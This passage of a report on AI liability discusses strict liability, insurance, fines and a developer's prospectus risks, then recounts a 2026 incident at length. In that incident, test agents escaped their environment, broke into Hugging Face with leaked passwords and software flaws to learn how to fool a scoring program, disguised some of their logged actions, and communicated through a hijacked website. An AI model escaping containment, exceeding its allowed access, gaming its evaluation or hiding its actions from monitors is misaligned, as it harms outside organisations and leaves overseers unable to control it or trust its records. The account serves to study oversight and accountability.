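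Strict liability also makes a firm consider the risk that remains. Even with the safeguard, a 1% chance of a $500 million loss means an expected loss of $5 million. Under negligence, a careful developer would pay none of this, so it would release a product that earned it $4 million. Under strict liability, it would not release the product, because it would lose $1 million on average.

Opponents reply that this can keep good products off the market. If users valued the same product at $10 million more than they paid for it, society would gain $9 million from its release, but the developer would still not release it. Deployers might also become careless if the developer always paid. The pharmacy would have less reason to employ a pharmacist to check the app's answers, though a court could make the pharmacy pay part of the cost.

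#### Compulsory insurance and fines

Strict liability does little to influence a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes. A start-up with $50 million can't lose more than $50 million, so it treats a $500 million disaster as a $50 million one. A law could require it to carry $500 million of insurance. The United States has a roughly similar system for nuclear power plants. Each site carries about $500 million of insurance, and after a serious accident all the operators contribute to a much larger fund.

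Insurance only improves safety if the insurer can tell whether the developer has the safeguard. On average, covering the loss costs $10 million without the safeguard and $5 million with it. An insurer that can tell may charge developers without the safeguard more, but one that charges everybody the same premium removes even the start-up's small incentive to be careful. Compulsory cover could also shut out small firms, or let insurers decide which models the public gets.

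A regulator can fine a developer before anyone is hurt, and a fine doesn't require a victim who can afford a lawyer. A developer that expects to pay a fifth of the loss will buy the safeguard only if going without it adds more than $1 million in expected cost. If the chance of detection is 25%, the fine has to exceed $4 million. The main objection is that officials have to know which safeguards are worth requiring, and they may require the wrong ones.

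Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would award extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, since nobody may be able to collect compensation after an actual catastrophe. Developers would then pay for risks that ordinary damages don't cover. But a judge would have to estimate how bad an accident might have been, and experts' estimates could differ by a factor of a thousand.

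### What insurers will cover

Ordinary business insurance may cover some AI harm because the policy doesn't mention it. Insurers have begun to change this. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had sought permission from American regulators to offer policies that exclude AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

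Insurers are nervous partly because one faulty model can harm many of their customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $1 million of cover each, and each business has a 1% chance of claiming the full amount. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, or $10 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer owes $1 billion.

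Specialist policies cover narrower risks. Armilla, a start-up, began selling one through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla first tests a business's AI tool, and the policy covers legal claims if the tool later performs much worse. A drop in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% might trigger a payment, but not if its accuracy had always been 85%. Such a policy suits a bank with a customer chatbot better than a developer worried about a cyberattack by its own model.

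There is little public evidence that insurers charge careful customers less for AI coverage. Armilla's tests and the quarterly audits offered by AIUC could make this possible by showing insurers which customers are careful. Cyber insurance is a somewhat encouraging precedent. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. But those insurers had thousands of claims to learn from, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

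### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe its risks. In Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, 93 of the 335 pages concern risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) had seen the prospectus in September. It warned that customers and users could sue over the actions of rogue agents, which can work in a customer's systems for days at a time. An agent might delete data or make payments that nobody can easily reverse. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents* lists questions that Anthropic considers unsettled:

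- whether the law will treat AI systems like online platforms, which American law largely protects from claims over what their users post
- whether an agent's actions are a product, a service or something else
- when, if ever, an agent can legally commit the person or company using it
- whether the limits on liability in Anthropic's contracts will hold up.

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave a partial answer that month. He rejected the idea of agents that "break loose" and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. He also asked whether an innocent user should be responsible when a tool does something unexpected.

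Companies have a reason to list every possible risk, because shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about. The list is therefore weak evidence of how likely each risk is. Facts about existing obligations are more useful. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that the FTC has an open inquiry into Anthropic. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has also promised to cover some of other parties' losses without a cap, and that its insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

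Anthropic reached that settlement with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It came to about $3,000 a book, and the total is far larger than any known payment over a chatbot's advice. US copyright law sets minimum damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove how much they had lost. The patient on warfarin has no such minimum to rely on and would have to prove every part of her claim.

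Anthropic also told investors that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It warned that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, would have enough capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). If the damage exceeded both the insurance and the company's assets, the victims would bear the rest unless taxpayers covered it.

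## What happened when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human had told them to do this. OpenAI staff, Hugging Face, outside researchers and state officials have since investigated, each with different information and powers.

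The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI turns off some safeguards for such tests to measure the most a model can do. The agents used leaked passwords and previously unknown software flaws to reach the internet and take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they copied some private data and code, but OpenAI's customers were unaffected. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sold to the public, played a smaller part.

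The break-in did not help the agents pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They carried on because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had got the answer, but OpenAI's version did not.

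### What OpenAI's staff knew

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test in which agents were exchanging messages | On-call staff, who advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that an intruder had gained administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI's leaders for incident response, who did not know about the messages |
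| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected an intruder |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a separate one | The public |

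Two groups inside OpenAI had therefore seen the agents' messages before 5 July, but the leaders who most needed to know about them had not. The company repaired the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

The decision of 27 June has a fairly innocent explanation. A model in a hacking test is supposed to hack, so an alert about suspicious network activity may have looked like a sign that the test was working. The discovery on 5 July was harder to dismiss, because the service the agents had taken over was part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said the same report showed that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

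OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, a test could continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company made that judgement already knowing what the agents had done.

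OpenAI says it briefed the board's safety committee after the intrusion, but it is still unclear whether the committee had heard about any of the early signs.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous AI system running on an unknown model. The company had closed the flaws, replaced the stolen passwords and told the police. Its investigators tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked them because the evidence looked like hacking, so they used a downloadable model instead. OpenAI had turned off similar safeguards for its own test, so for a few days Hugging Face's investigators worked under tighter restrictions than the intruder.

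OpenAI and the State of California give different accounts of how the company learned of the attack. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has said that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

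The technical report gives the fullest timeline. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity on its systems, but nobody yet connected this to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those passwords after the attack, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

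If this sequence is right, OpenAI discovered the activity on its own systems but needed Hugging Face's help to understand what its agents had done. Both short versions omit that OpenAI's staff had seen agents exceed their limits weeks earlier, though California alleges elsewhere in the complaint that the company "ignored or missed" such signs. The omission matters because carrying on after noticing a danger is usually harder to excuse than failing to notice it.

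Hugging Face could protect its systems and publish what it knew, but it couldn't inspect OpenAI's records. It could also sue, though a victim may be reluctant to sue a company it works closely with. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face special access to its cybersecurity models, and Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration.

### What the outside investigators could ask

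OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

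Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had joined the exchange of messages and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. This corrected OpenAI's statement in July that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. To prevent another attack, OpenAI would therefore have to do more than hide the solutions.

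In roughly 7% of the records that the researchers checked, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. Investigators, regulators and courts rely on such records. If future agents can falsify them more thoroughly, a developer might be unable to give an accurate account even if it wanted to.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May. It also excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's response and its plans to prevent another incident. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, although the researchers say they noted any important removals. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

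The researchers also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but they could report almost nothing about what managers did. Mission Local quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, as saying it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

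### Why SB 53 did not apply

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. According to Mission Local, the law covers only a short list of events outside evaluations.

Most of SB 53's list clearly doesn't fit. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and the damage was nowhere near the law's threshold for a catastrophe. Deception comes closest, because some agents disguised their own records. The law excludes deception during a test only if the test was designed to bring it out, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The lawyer would still have to show that the deception was evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which is harder when the agents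 were trying to cheat on a test.

Snow spoke 16 days before the researchers published their finding about disguised records. The office later told Mission Local that the state did not intend SB 53 to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is reasonable for incidents such as a stolen laptop, but it is odd for a law about loss of control not to cover hundreds of agents attacking another company for two days.

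Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed.

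The proposal would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It might not cover agents that take over a public website holding nothing confidential, and it would not require a developer to report a break-in on its own systems, even though one preceded this attack. A common rule would still help the public, and also OpenAI, because its competitors would have to disclose their incidents too.

### Letters and subpoenas

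California's emergency office had no report to review, but other officials began asking OpenAI for records. On 4 August, fifteen Republican attorneys general wrote to the company, telling it to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack until it could show that the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* lists the states involved, which include Texas, Florida and Alabama.

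The letter, published by the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2026), asks OpenAI to keep everything about earlier intrusions by its models, any model that left notes for future versions of itself, and employees' complaints and recommendations about safety. The last request could matter a great deal because two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had worked on its investigation of the attack. The company denies that it dismissed them for raising concerns.

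According to the Alabama Attorney General (2026), the state issued a subpoena on 24 August. A subpoena is a legal demand for information that, unlike a letter, a court can enforce.

In a reply to OpenAI published on 2 September, Representative Greg Casar called the company's answers "insufficient" and complained that it had not released its logs (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). A week later, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised another incident in a letter. Outside researchers had found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had taken over an abandoned German website and used it to communicate for weeks. Outsiders could discover this because the agents had left their messages on a public website. According to Mission Local, the incident took place in May, and OpenAI had not disclosed it before Reuters reported it.

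### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation on 16 November in San Francisco. No court has yet tested the allegations.

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure, closely monitored environments, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of failing to set up the continuous monitoring described in its safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so this allegation could in principle also lead to a penalty under that law.

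The technical report may help the state here, because in it OpenAI says its monitoring of models' reasoning had focused on internal coding work, and much less on research tests like this one. OpenAI's best defence will probably depend on the exact wording of its earlier promises, because a general statement that it monitors its models is harder to prove false than a promise to watch every test.

The second claim is public nuisance, which a state can bring against conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community, such as polluting a river. California argues that any computer connected to the internet could be at risk the next time OpenAI loses control. OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed a handful of organisations, not the public, and that a future attack is only a possibility. But a state that could sue only after an attack on a hospital would be acting too late.

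#### More than 80 losses of control

The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July, OpenAI had publicly described only "a small number of cases" in which its models used other people's exposed passwords, including four accounts in the Hugging Face attack and a few in other tests.

These two figures may count different things. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that took over a company's servers could each count as a loss of control. OpenAI said in July that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face attack. The public can't tell how serious the 80 were without a description of each.

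*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing its investigations. The attorney general alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with him already requires senior managers to meet his office every quarter, but those meetings are apparently of little use if the company withholds records.

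#### What the court could order

The state is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions that the state says the agents took against Hugging Face, they would owe $88 million. Even $88 million is small for a company that was worth about $500 billion at its 2025 restructuring.

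The other remedies could matter more. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants the court to forbid the unfair practices and order the return of money that people and organisations lost because of them. It has also asked for an order to end the alleged nuisance, which might require OpenAI to change how it tests its models. In August, the 15 attorneys general could only request such a change.

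*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab had found. The company also pointed to its technical report, the outside investigation, its warnings to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. Its defence is reasonable on disclosure, since SB 53 apparently required none of this. But other labs having the same problem doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

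OpenAI named its four outside evaluators on the day California sued it (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). It had already promised in the September accord to use outside evaluators, so the lawsuit may not have prompted the announcement.

The case could also make companies less willing to invite investigators. The state's complaint includes the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents that also appear in the report by Wijk and colleagues. A cautious lawyer might now advise an AI company to keep researchers out, though the company could not do so if investigations were compulsory.

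#### Other legal routes

Vivian Dong of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology told MLex (2026) that state consumer laws are flexible enough to apply to cases like this one. A state could, for example, sue over false advertising.

Computer crime law is a worse fit. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) discusses whether a company could be liable under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when the intruder is an autonomous agent. The Act mainly punishes people who knowingly or intentionally get into computers without permission. A person who hacked Hugging Face to cheat in an exam would be an obvious target for prosecutors, but OpenAI says nobody directed its agents to do it. Prosecutors would have to find the necessary intent elsewhere, perhaps in a decision to continue a test that staff knew was attacking outside systems.

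### Other companies and another victim

OpenAI was not the only developer with this problem. Within about two weeks of its disclosure, Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents.

Anthropic's first search of its test records missed a case, so any company's count of incidents, including OpenAI's, may be incomplete even if the company honestly reports every incident it knows of. The victim may not notice an incident either, particularly if the agent only used a leaked password to read a few files.

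OpenAI did not report its model's June break-in at Australia's Medicare data portal until September. But nine days after agents first got into its systems, Hugging Face learned whose they were, largely because it had detected the attack and kept good evidence.

Australia's government had much more power to respond than Hugging Face did, because it could promise new rules for every frontier AI company operating in the country. A private company in the same position could improve its security, complain to officials or go to court. The response to an AI incident may therefore depend as much on who the victim is as on what the agents did.

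### What each forum could do

Customers and investors have known about OpenAI's role since 21 July, but the effect on its business is hard to see. In August the company said it would slow model development, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It still released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, then paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and resumed on 1 October. Customers who worried about safety had a reason to leave, but the attack had not affected their data or interrupted their service.

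| Forum | What it learned, and when | What it could impose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's managers and board | Staff saw signs from late May, and the company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July | Stop tests, shut down a model, discipline staff |
| Hugging Face | It detected an intruder by mid-July and learned on 20 July whose agents were responsible | Publish its findings, tell the police, sue |
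| METR and Redwood Research | They studied the agents' messages and reasoning from 29 July | Public criticism, within limits that OpenAI set |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | It had decided by 10 August that the attack was not reportable | Nothing for an event outside SB 53 |
| State attorneys general | OpenAI told California about more than 80 losses of control before the suit of 16 November | Subpoenas and lawsuits |
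| San Francisco Superior Court | It received California's allegations on 16 November | Orders to change practices, repayment, penalties of $2,500 per violation |
| Customers and investors | They learned of OpenAI's role on 21 July and read the detailed reports on 26 August | Lost sales, or a lower price for OpenAI's shares |
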